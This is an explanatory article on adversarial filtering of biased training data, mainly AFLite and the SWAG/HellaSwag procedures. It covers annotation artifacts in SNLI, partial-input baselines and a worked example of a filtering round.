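# Adversarial Filtering of Biased Training Examples

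## What adversarial filtering is and the problem it addresses

Adversarial filtering is a method for cleaning a machine-learning model's training data. A first model, the adversary, identifies examples that it can solve from superficial hints. Researchers remove those examples and train the final model on the rest, hoping that without the hints it will learn something that carries over to new data. The best-known version, AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), dates from 2019 and 2020. Researchers have tried it mainly on language tasks and, less often, on images.

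### A word that gives away the answer

The problem is easiest to see in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In one pair from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the first sentence is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." and the second is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The right answer is contradiction. A person works this out from knowing that someone who sells sticks takes money for them, but a program can reach the same answer just by detecting the word "not".

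Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use this pair to illustrate that negation words are strong signs of contradiction throughout the corpus. A program can exploit this pattern without reading the first sentence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a model trained only on second sentences associated contradiction most closely with the words "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

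Each pair in SNLI is an example, and the answer attached to it is its label. A classifier is a program that assigns labels, and its training set is the labelled examples it learns from. Most classifiers in this literature start as general-purpose networks already trained on large amounts of text or many images. Researchers then fine-tune these networks, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task. The network converts each input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and inputs that it treats as similar have similar embeddings. AFLite works on these embeddings, not on the words themselves.

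The word "not" is a shallow cue, a simple feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being what the task is about. Many papers call it a spurious feature. The core feature is the part of the input that determines the right label in any dataset for the task. Here it is the relation between selling sticks and taking money for them. The same distinction applies to images. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the bird is the core feature and the land or water behind it is the shallow cue. Dataset bias, or an annotation artifact, is a link between shallow cues and labels that comes from how people collected the data.

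### How the cues got into SNLI

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset built with about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A worker saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly 100 times as many as any earlier resource of the kind, divided almost equally among the three labels.

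The cues come from the shortcuts that people take when they have to write many sentences quickly. Fast ways to make a caption false include adding "not", writing that someone is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity, and replacing a dog with a cat. For a sentence that might be true, workers often added a purpose, such as "to help provide for her family". Careless labelling does not explain the cues. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other people chose a label without seeing the writer's choice, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of those cases.

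The instructions may have introduced some of the cues. They gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption for two dogs running through a field, and Gururangan and colleagues later found "outdoors" and "animal" among the five words most typical of entailment. The researchers also observe that even the most telling words are fairly rare, so the bias consists of many small habits and banning a short list of words would not remove it. They also note that the bias does not make any individual pair wrong. The woman with the bamboo sticks is a valid contradiction, and the bias is in the proportions of the whole collection.

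### Why an ordinary test misses the problem

Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs each for testing and development, and left 550,152 for training. Each original caption occurs in only one of the three sets, so a model cannot do well on the test by remembering first sentences. But the same pool of workers wrote the second sentences for all three sets under the same instructions, so if "not" signals contradiction in the training set, it also does in the test set.

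This is an in-distribution test, meaning that the test examples are collected in the same way as the training data. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022) defines the condition formally. For input X and label Y, a test is in-distribution when P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), and out-of-distribution when the two differ. When they are equal, a rule's expected test accuracy is the share of the common population on which it is right, regardless of why it is right. Two rules that give the same answers on nearly all of that population therefore get nearly the same score, even if one uses both sentences and the other counts negations.

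*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which a classifier has to tell moons from stars. It can use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position in the frame, which correlated with the type of object in both the training and the test pictures. All three rules work on the ordinary test. People use shape, but the simple network in the experiment learned position. Randomly changing the sizes of the objects would expose a classifier that relied on counting pixels.

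Models therefore also need an out-of-distribution test, which uses independently collected examples where the dataset's shallow cues may not hold. Accuracy can be much lower on this test than on one drawn from the same dataset. According to the 2022 survey, BERT-base, a pretrained language model from 2018, loses more than 20% of its accuracy on language-understanding tasks when the test data come from a different source. An independent test may have shallow cues of its own, but they are less likely to be the same as the original dataset's.

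A network could in principle learn the core feature and ignore the cue. It tends not to, because it learns simple features first. Fazla and Hashemi give a condition for when this happens. Let α be the share of training examples in which the cue points to the right label, β^s the strength of the shallow cue and β^c the strength of the core feature. The cue comes first if

β^s(2α − 1) > β^c.

At α = 0.5 the left side is zero and the cue has no influence, however conspicuous it is. At α = 0.95 the factor is 0.9, so a cue only slightly stronger than the core feature is enough to satisfy the condition. The proof covers only two classes and an idealised network, but a real network trained on Waterbirds learned in the same order, and its response to the background settled long before its response to the bird. When the condition holds, examples in which the cue agrees with the label have a low error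 early in training and the others have a high one, whatever the quality of their core features.

### The idea of filtering

If shallow cues make examples easy for a simple model, then an example that is easy for such a model may contain one. AFLite uses this idea to filter a dataset. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the dataset, has each predict the labels of the examples it did not see, removes the examples that the classifiers most reliably get right, and repeats. This does not require anyone to identify the cues beforehand. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, call this a bottom-up approach, in contrast to methods that start from a researcher's list of suspected biases and so can address only those biases.

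One of the SNLI pairs their filter removed was "The dog is catching a treat" followed by "The cat is not catching a treat", labeled as a contradiction. The second sentence contains both "cat" and "not". Read strictly, it doesn't contradict the first, since the dog can catch a treat while the cat does nothing. The filter kept the pair "People are throwing tomatoes at each other" and "The people are having a food fight", an entailment that depends on knowing what a food fight is.

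The weakness of this approach is that it assumes easy examples are easy for a bad reason. The same filter also removed a pair in which the first sentence describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and the second is "A man smiles." The second sentence does follow from the first, and the pair is easy because the core feature is easy. Predictability alone cannot distinguish such pairs from those that are easy for a bad reason, and much of the later argument over filtering is about this problem.

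### Three things with similar names

Adversarial filtering leaves every input unchanged, which sets it apart from most work with "adversarial" in the title. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with small changes, chosen to do the most damage, that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) shows a photograph that a network correctly classifies as a golden retriever but misclassifies as a cabbage butterfly after a change too slight to see.

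Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the network on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced a network's errors on handwritten digits this way. The method gives the model new, distorted inputs, whereas filtering only removes examples. Filtering also addresses a different problem, cues such as "not" in SNLI, which got into the data without any attacker.

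In another line of work, people write the adversarial examples. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave writers a short passage and a target label and asked for a second sentence that a trained model would misclassify. Writers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked that the sentences that fooled the model deserved their labels, and the team then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process. Three rounds produced 162,865 training pairs. This method is slow and every sentence costs money, but it produces new text, whereas filtering needs only computing time but can't add examples that the original dataset lacks. Le Bras and colleagues use Adversarial NLI as one of their out-of-distribution tests of filtering.

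### From building tests to choosing training data

The term comes from work on benchmarks, the shared tests researchers use to compare models. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next after a video caption. A language model wrote many wrong endings, and a committee of simple classifiers replaced those that were easy to tell from the real ones. In this first sense, adversarial filtering changed the wrong answers within a question without changing the number of questions. People scored 88%, while the best models at the time scored below 60%.

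BERT soon passed 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) found that it still picked the right ending 74.8% of the time when the context was hidden, compared with 25% for guessing. The machine-written endings still had a style that BERT could detect and the 2018 committee could not. The team ran the filter again with a better text generator and with BERT as the adversary, and got 70,000 questions on which people scored 95.6% and the largest BERT scored 47.3%. A filter removes only the cues its adversary can find, and that limit applies to every later version.

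AFLite appeared the same year in *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), which collected pronoun puzzles, such as whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large." Unlike the earlier method, AFLite deletes whole examples, so it needs no spare answers, and it uses embeddings computed once, which avoids retraining a large network in every round. It cut about 47,000 puzzles to 12,282. The team released some 31,000 of the discarded puzzles as additional training data, and the paper's best model, at 79.1%, was trained on the full set of 41,000. In 2019 the filter was meant to make the test harder, and nobody was yet proposing that models would be better off without the easy examples.

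Gururangan and colleagues had considered that proposal a year earlier and had doubts. They pointed out that if every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the word would become a cue for the other two classes. Easy examples also teach real facts, such as that a dog is an animal. They thought it might be better to balance the cues across the labels.

Le Bras and colleagues made the opposite case at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2020. Their paper still presents filtered datasets as harder benchmarks, but it also claims that models trained on the examples left after filtering generalise better to independently created tests. They applied AFLite to SNLI, two other language datasets and ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. Yejin Choi of the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote all four papers, from *SWAG* to this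 one, so they are not independent of one another.

Most of the evidence on the training claim comes from models in common use between 2018 and 2022, including BERT, RoBERTa, and the image networks ResNet and EfficientNet, each fine-tuned or trained on a single dataset. It is unclear how far the claim extends to much larger models trained on mixed data. The underlying problem persists even when language models write the examples instead of crowd workers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's second sentences was right on 72% of SNLI's evaluation pairs and 88% of pairs written by GPT-4.

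In 2025 and 2026, researchers have mainly used the filtering loop to audit benchmarks, especially multimodal ones, which combine text with images or video. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, adapted it to remove questions that a model can answer from the text alone. They found that more than half of the counting questions in one video benchmark had the answer "2". Researchers have also filtered text benchmarks. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, cut TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 790 question pairs to 476. The number of negations was the most informative of their six surface features.

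The other current use is selecting small training subsets, with methods that share AFLite's premise but use different procedures. Fazla and Hashemi score the difficulty of core and shallow features separately and train on as little as 10% of the data. In *Truth in the Few*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) discard training questions that a multimodal model answers about equally well with and without the image, along with some that fail other checks. They train one model on 5,159 of the 54,931 examples.

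## Testing whether shallow cues solve a dataset

Filtering discards data, so it helps to check first whether a dataset has shallow cues that justify the loss. The usual check is a partial-input test, which hides part of the input needed for the task and measures how well a classifier does without it. In NLI, the hidden part is normally the first sentence. Nobody can tell whether "A man is asleep" contradicts a sentence they haven't seen, so a classifier that reads only the second sentence should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

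### Hiding the first sentence

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*: the researcher removes the first sentence from every training and test pair, trains a new model on the shortened training pairs, and scores it on the shortened test pairs. The new model is essential because a model trained on full pairs was not trained on inputs with a sentence missing, so its answers might reflect the odd input rather than any cue, as Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. Natural language inference (NLI) researchers call the second sentence the "hypothesis" and the retrained model a "hypothesis-only baseline".

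Always choosing the most common label on SNLI is right 34.3% of the time. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, and it scored 67.0% from second sentences alone. Bigger models do only slightly better. Also using only second sentences, Le Bras and colleagues got 71.5% with BERT and 72.0% with RoBERTa on SNLI's development pairs, against 92.6% for RoBERTa with both sentences. Learning the cues doesn't require the full dataset, since RoBERTa still reached 70.4% when trained on a random 92,000 of the 550,000 pairs.

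A score of 72% overstates the share of pairs that cues decide, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Suppose that cues decide a share k of the pairs and the classifier guesses at random among three labels on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/3, and a score of 0.72 gives k = 0.58. By this rough estimate, cues still decide more than half of the dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues also used their fastText classifier to split the test set into the pairs it got right and the pairs it got wrong. The best full-input model they tried scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the pairs fastText got right and 72.7% on the others. They concluded that models rely heavily on the cues. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the core feature may also be harder to detect in pairs without a cue, and the split cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

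SNLI is a bad case, but other NLI datasets have the same problem. On MultiNLI, a successor with sentences from many genres, Elazar and colleagues' best hypothesis-only model scored 61.7%, while always guessing the most common label scored 35.4%. The margin was only 10.5 points on RTE and 7.4 on WANLI, two other NLI datasets. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) summarises an earlier survey by Poliak and colleagues, in which hypothesis-only models beat the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

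### Finding the words responsible

A partial-input score does not identify the cue, a limit that the survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) notes. To find individual words, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

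PMI is zero when the word carries no information about the label, positive when the two attract each other and negative when they repel. Here are invented counts for "never" in 3,000 second sentences:

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "never" | 10 | 30 | 160 | 200 |
| Does not | 990 | 970 | 840 | 2,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

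For contradiction, p(word, label) is 160/3,000, or 0.053. If the word and the label were unrelated, it would be 200/3,000 × 1/3, or 0.022. The ratio is 2.4, and its natural logarithm, the PMI, is 0.88. The ratio is 0.45 for neutral (PMI −0.80) and 0.15 for entailment (PMI −1.90).

Raw PMI ranks rare words too high. A word that occurs twice, both times in contradictions, gets a ratio of 3, the highest possible with three equal classes, and would rank above "never". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the counts before computing PMI. Adding 100 to all six cells above lowers the PMI of "never" to 0.44 and that of the rare word to 0.01, so "never" ranks higher.

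Single words explain only part of the problem. A baseline by Le Bras and colleagues that used only word-label associations scored 54.5%, well below the 72.0% that RoBERTa scored using whole second sentences. Sentence length may explain part of the difference. Half of the second sentences with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments, probably because the quickest way to write a true caption is to delete words from the original.

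### Withholding the image

Visual question answering is the task of answering questions about pictures. Its counterpart to a hypothesis-only baseline is a question-only baseline, which is trained on questions and answers without the pictures. Feng and colleagues cite 2017 work by Goyal and colleagues showing that such a model could answer many questions in the standard dataset.

A far larger case comes from Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*. They took a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. On held-out questions it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, without ever receiving an X-ray. (Where a benchmark has no training set, the Test-set Stress-Test of Brown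 and colleagues trains the text-only model on some of the test questions and scores it on the others.)

Most researchers now run a "blind" test, which takes less compute because it involves no training. They give an existing multimodal model the question without the image. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four conditions: the full input, the image and answer options without the question, the question and options without the image, and the options alone. Because the model has not trained on the stripped data, a blind test does not show whether a right answer came from a cue in the wording, general knowledge, or exposure to the benchmark during pretraining.

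These tests also need to account for lucky guesses. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 on six benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, but that ratio includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes/no questions, so a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) addressed this problem by repeating the test. Its blind model passed 67 of 522 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 4 on all three, the pattern expected from guessing on two-way questions.

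The wording of the prompt also changes the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower in most question categories than when they left the image out and said nothing. Telling the model that the image is missing may therefore make a blind test underestimate how well the model can score without it.

Results differ so much between kinds of question that one average for a whole benchmark can mislead. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tested five models on questions from ten domains, including radiology, documents and video frames. The accuracy gained from seeing the image ranged from 0.012 in one domain to 0.773 in another. They also show why a small gain matters for training. Write A for the answer, Q for the question and V for the image, and H for the uncertainty that remains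 about the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording nearly settles the answer, this is close to zero, and training barely rewards a model for looking. The derivation does not depend on V being an image, so it applies equally to the first sentence of an NLI pair.

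### A low score does not clear the dataset

A partial-input test can find only cues in the part of the input it keeps. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each sentence in SNLI's sentence pairs, with nine combinations of code words that each corresponded to a label. For example, A in the first sentence and B in the second meant entailment, C with B meant contradiction, and E with B meant neutral. B was equally common with all three labels, and neither sentence's code word predicted the label by itself. A model that sees both code words can still label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence.

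They then looked for something similar in the real data. A BERT classifier limited to second sentences scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the first sentence, raised the score to 74.6%, so the model solved 15% of the pairs that had looked free of cues. In one of these pairs, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The model correctly answered contradiction, apparently because training captions that mention a camera tend to describe people smiling at it.

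Word overlap is another such cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that in 8.8% of SNLI's entailments, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. Neither a hypothesis-only model nor a PMI table built from second sentences can detect this overlap.

### A high score does not convict the model

A model trained on full inputs does not necessarily use every cue that a partial-input model can find. To test whether it does, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly. They kept the second sentence of each pair and rewrote the first so that the correct label changed. For the second sentence "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the setting in the first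 sentence from a lush green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

A model that relied only on the cue in the second sentence would get nearly all of these wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI, got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, neutral pairs rewritten as entailments. Its average over the six kinds was about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test. A word-counting model scored 16% overall. So RoBERTa does use the first sentence, though the paper's title somewhat overstates this.

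Elazar and colleagues automated the idea by replacing the first sentence with one drawn at random from another pair, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer. They then count how often the model changes an earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time. Models trained on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, did so at least 97% of the time, even though a question-only model had scored as high as 98.5% there. Both datasets contain strong cues, but the MultiNLI models relied on them heavily and the SQuAD2.0 models hardly at all. A model that relies on word overlap will still pass this test, because random pairs share few words.

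Reliance on shallow cues also varies between models trained on the same data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI, kept those with a statistically reliable link to a label, and edited each pattern out of real examples without changing the right answer. They counted a trained model as using a pattern if removing it made the model less confident in the label linked to it. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa used six. The same procedure found no patterns that the models used for sentiment classification.

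### Whether recent models still rely on cues

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, built a test for general-purpose multimodal models, which have no single training set to inspect. They started with the 11,225 questions that GPT-4o got wrong out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that a misleading cue seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. For each error, the team generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept the question if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse with the cue present. That left 124 cues, each with one original question and ten synthetic ones, for a total of 1,364 questions.

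SpuriVerse tested fifteen models on its original questions, and none reached the 40.7% expected from random guessing; the best got 37.9%. These low scores partly reflect how the questions were selected, since GPT-4o had failed them all and other models probably share many of its weaknesses. The synthetic images are fairer evidence. OpenAI's o3, which played no part in the selection, scored 50.0% on them and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, though the ordinary questions may be easier. SpuriVerse shows that such failures exist and are varied, but it cannot show how common they are, and its 124 questions are a small fraction of the 55,911 it started from.

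Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the synthetic images raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original questions with cues it had not trained on. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%, so the habits that cause errors on SpuriVerse may be useful on other questions.

In the most recent language study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted every noun from NLI pairs, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to label. They then measured how much of its margin over chance each model kept. Seven large language models that answered directly, along with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, kept 36–72% of that margin on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model. Model size made little difference. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), but it was tested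 on only 400 pairs from each.

The models might have memorised MultiNLI, so the researchers also had language models write new pairs, which volunteers checked. All eight models kept more of their margin on pairs written in MultiNLI's style than on pairs written without its known cues, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show how much the models use the cues when the nouns are present, and the researchers consider it more informative about the benchmark than about the models.

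### When to filter and when to collect new data

There is a good case for filtering when the partial-input score is far above the score from always guessing the most common label, and a swap or edit test shows that the trained model follows the cue. MultiNLI meets both conditions. SQuAD2.0 meets only the first, so filtering it would remove training data to fix a problem that its models mostly don't have.

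The dataset must also contain enough examples in which the cue predicts the wrong label. In the invented table above, keeping ten sentences with "never" from each label would make the word uninformative, but it would mean deleting the other 170. If no entailment contained "never", deletion could not balance the word, and somebody would have to write new entailments that use it. Similarly, if models can answer nearly all the questions in an image dataset without seeing the images, filtering would leave almost nothing, and somebody would have to write new questions.

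New data helps only if it is collected differently. Both lay people and experts wrote sentences for *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset. The three words most typical of contradiction were all negations in the lay data, but only one of the top three was a negation in the expert data. The experts may have habits of their own, which a model trained on lay sentences would not reveal. The image-question benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) passes the blind test, since six open models scored between about 1% and 9% without the image.

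A high score on incomplete input does not always call for a fix. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models could still answer many questions in BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, after part of the wording was removed, because the models had learned the facts. If the benchmark is meant to test biomedical knowledge, filtering out those questions would remove what it is meant to test. The same knowledge is a shortcut when the task is to read an X-ray, because a model can answer without using the image.

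Adding examples to the training set takes less work than either option and can be tried first. Elazar and colleagues added randomly swapped pairs, labelled neutral, to MultiNLI's training set. T5-large, another pretrained language model, then responded correctly to 99.7% of swaps, up from 71.5%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. However, the added pairs have the same form as the test, so this improvement does not establish that the model would do better on independently collected data.

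## Running the filter step by step

Filtering requires a score for each example, rather than the single score that a partial-input test gives a whole dataset, and these scores change as the dataset shrinks. The two main procedures compute them in much the same way. They train a classifier on part of the data, test it on the rest, change or delete the examples that were too easy, and repeat with a new split.

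### Replacing wrong answers: the SWAG procedure

In one of the *SWAG* questions by Zellers and colleagues, a woman takes a seat at a piano on stage, and in the right ending, which comes from the video's next caption, she sets her fingers on the keys. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and nine of these were in play at any time. Each round had five steps:

1. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
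2. Train a committee of simple classifiers on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. For each question in the 20%, find the easy wrong endings, which are those that the committee rates below the real ending.
4. Replace two of the easy endings with unused ones that the committee rates higher.
5. Draw a new split and train again.

Here f is the committee's rating, x⁺ is the real ending, x⁻ is a wrong ending currently in use, and u is an unused wrong ending. The ending x⁻ is easy if f(x⁺) > f(x⁻), and u can replace it if f(u) > f(x⁻). The replacement therefore only has to be harder than x⁻, and hard endings accumulate over many rounds.

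The committee had four classifiers. One used the length of the text and how predictable a language model found it, another averaged the meanings of the words, a third used short word sequences, and the fourth used the order of common words. To save time, the first 100 rounds used only the classifier based on length and predictability. Filtering against this classifier alone did not lower the full committee's accuracy. The committee's accuracy fell substantially only after the other three were added, from about 60% at the start to close to chance.

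This procedure needs many wrong answers to begin with because it uses them up quickly. There were 1,023 candidates for nine places, more than 100 for each. Some of the candidates also have to be good enough to fool the classifier. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers and colleagues ran the loop again with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% with *SWAG*'s old endings, but it fell below 30% with endings from GPT, a better text generator (guessing gives 25%). Longer endings were easier to classify, since a longer text has more places for a telltale mistake. On endings for how-to articles, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% for one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three.

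Most datasets have no such surplus. An SNLI pair has one second sentence and one label, so replacing that sentence would mean writing a new one and paying someone to check its label. Even *SWAG* needed human checks after the filter ran, because an ending that a classifier gets wrong may just be a good ending. Workers judged a third of the generated endings they read to be likely continuations, and the finished dataset cost $23,000, about 20 cents a question.

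The classifier also has to be retrained in every round. The old one already rated the new endings highly, so testing it on them again would only repeat that result. A classifier trained on the new endings may find another style they share. Retraining took little compute for *SWAG*'s small committee but not for *HellaSwag*, which reset BERT to its pretrained state and fine-tuned it again each time. In some rounds, training failed and BERT did no better than guessing, so *HellaSwag* left the endings unchanged.

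### Deleting examples: AFLite

AFLite, which deletes whole examples, fine-tunes a model only once, as a warm-up, instead of repeatedly. For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a random 10% of the training pairs, about 55,000. They then ran the other pairs through this model and kept the numbers from its last layer before the output as embeddings, which stay fixed for the rest of the procedure. Because of the fine-tuning, the embeddings reflect whatever predicts the labels in this dataset, including both cues and core features.

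The researchers then discarded the warm-up pairs. The warm-up model had trained on the labels of those pairs, so its embeddings of them could contain the answers and make their scores too high. Sakaguchi and colleagues discarded 6,000 of their 53,000 pronoun puzzles, leaving about 47,000 to filter. For ImageNet, Le Bras and colleagues had to train the warm-up network from scratch and used 20% of the images. Namjoo and colleagues, who had only 790 question pairs, skipped the warm-up and took embeddings from an existing general-purpose model.

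The filter itself works on a shrinking set S, which starts as all the examples outside the warm-up sample:

1. Split S at random into a training part of t examples and a held-out part containing the rest.
2. Train a linear classifier on the embeddings and labels of the training part, and have it predict the labels of the held-out part.
3. Do this for m random splits in total.
4. Compute each example's predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that match its label.
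5. Among the examples that score at least τ, delete the k with the highest scores, or all of them if there are fewer than k.
6. Stop if the round deleted fewer than k examples or if no more than n remain. Otherwise go back to the first step.

For each label, a linear classifier multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the label with the highest total. The classifier is usually logistic regression, which trains quickly even on tens of thousands of examples. Only classifiers that did not train on an example predict its label, so memorising the example cannot raise its score.

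AFLite works from the full input, unlike a partial-input test, so on NLI it can also detect cues that involve both sentences, such as word overlap.

The loop scores each example separately, so it can delete one example and keep another that belongs with it. Sakaguchi and colleagues collected their puzzles in twins, two nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and about a third of the puzzles left after filtering had no twin. When Namjoo and colleagues ran AFLite on questions that each have a true and a false answer, they put both answers on the same side of every split, averaged their scores, and kept or deleted them together.

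Examples that share a source can also inflate the scores. Brown and colleagues found this when they scored the questions of VSI-Bench, a video benchmark, using only text features. Their classifier reached 43.0 when questions about the same scene could fall on both sides of the split, and 38.8 when all questions about a scene stayed on one side. SNLI has a similar structure, because each worker wrote three sentences for the same caption.

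### What the loop tries to minimise

Le Bras and colleagues justify the loop with a quantity they call representation bias. It is the expected accuracy of a given kind of classifier, using the given embeddings, on examples it was not trained on. If this accuracy is no better than chance, the embeddings no longer help that kind of classifier predict new labels. The aim is to find a subset of at least n examples with the lowest possible representation bias.

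Let T be the held-out part of S and q(T) the probability of drawing that part. Let c_T(i) be 1 if the classifier trained on the rest of S gets example i right, and 0 if it does not. Representation bias is the average accuracy over all possible held-out parts:

R(S) = Σ_T q(T) × (1/|T|) × Σ_{i in T} c_T(i).

This formula goes through the splits one at a time and, for each split, through its examples. Going through the examples first gives the same total:

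R(S) = Σ_i Σ_{T containing i} q(T) × c_T(i) / |T|.

Now suppose that all held-out parts have the same size and are equally likely. Example i then falls in the held-out part with probability |T|/|S|. Write s(i) for the probability that the classifier gets i right when this happens, which is the example's predictability score for an unlimited number of splits. The inner sum becomes (|T|/|S|) × s(i)/|T|. The |T| cancels and leaves

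R(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ_i s(i).

Representation bias is therefore the average predictability score. This is the reason for deleting the examples with the highest scores, since they contribute most to the total. (The formal definition by Le Bras and colleagues includes the factor 1/|S| in the score itself, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

Finding the best subset exactly is infeasible. After the warm-up, SNLI has about 495,000 training pairs, and the number of ways to keep 182,000 of them has more than 140,000 digits. Computing R exactly for even one subset would require a classifier for every possible held-out part. AFLite therefore uses two approximations. It estimates each score from m random splits, and it searches greedily, deleting the examples with the worst current scores and never restoring them.

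The greedy rule can make poor choices because the scores depend on one another. Deleting an example removes it from the training data used to score the others, and an example may score highly because of others that the filter is about to delete. A more careful search would retrain without each candidate to see how the remaining scores change, but Le Bras and colleagues left this out to save computing time. They also describe a version that deletes one example at a time and another that deletes k examples at random, with higher-scoring examples more likely to be chosen. They did not test either against the version they used.

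### One round by hand

The table shows ten invented NLI pairs from a larger dataset, with m = 8 and τ = 0.75. Suppose all ten fell in the held-out part of every split, so each has eight predictions. Suppose also that k is just large enough to delete every pair in the dataset with seven or more correct predictions.

| | First sentence | Second sentence | Label | Correct of 8, round 1 | Correct of 8, round 2 |
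|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man is playing a guitar. | The man is not playing music. | Contradiction | 8 | deleted |
| 2 | A boy is kicking a ball. | The boy is sleeping. | Contradiction | 7 | deleted |
| 3 | A dog runs through a field. | An animal is outdoors. | Entailment | 7 | deleted |
| 4 | A baby is laughing loudly. | The baby is not making a sound. | Contradiction | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | A woman is buying bread. | She is buying bread to feed her family. | Neutral | 5 | 7 |
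| 6 | A child holds a red balloon. | The child's balloon is blue. | Contradiction | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | A man hands coins to a cashier. | The man is paying. | Entailment | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | Two people sit on a bench. | They are waiting for a bus. | Neutral | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | A girl wears a yellow coat. | The girl is not cold. | Neutral | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | A man stands alone in a kitchen. | The man is not in a crowd. | Entailment | 1 | 3 |

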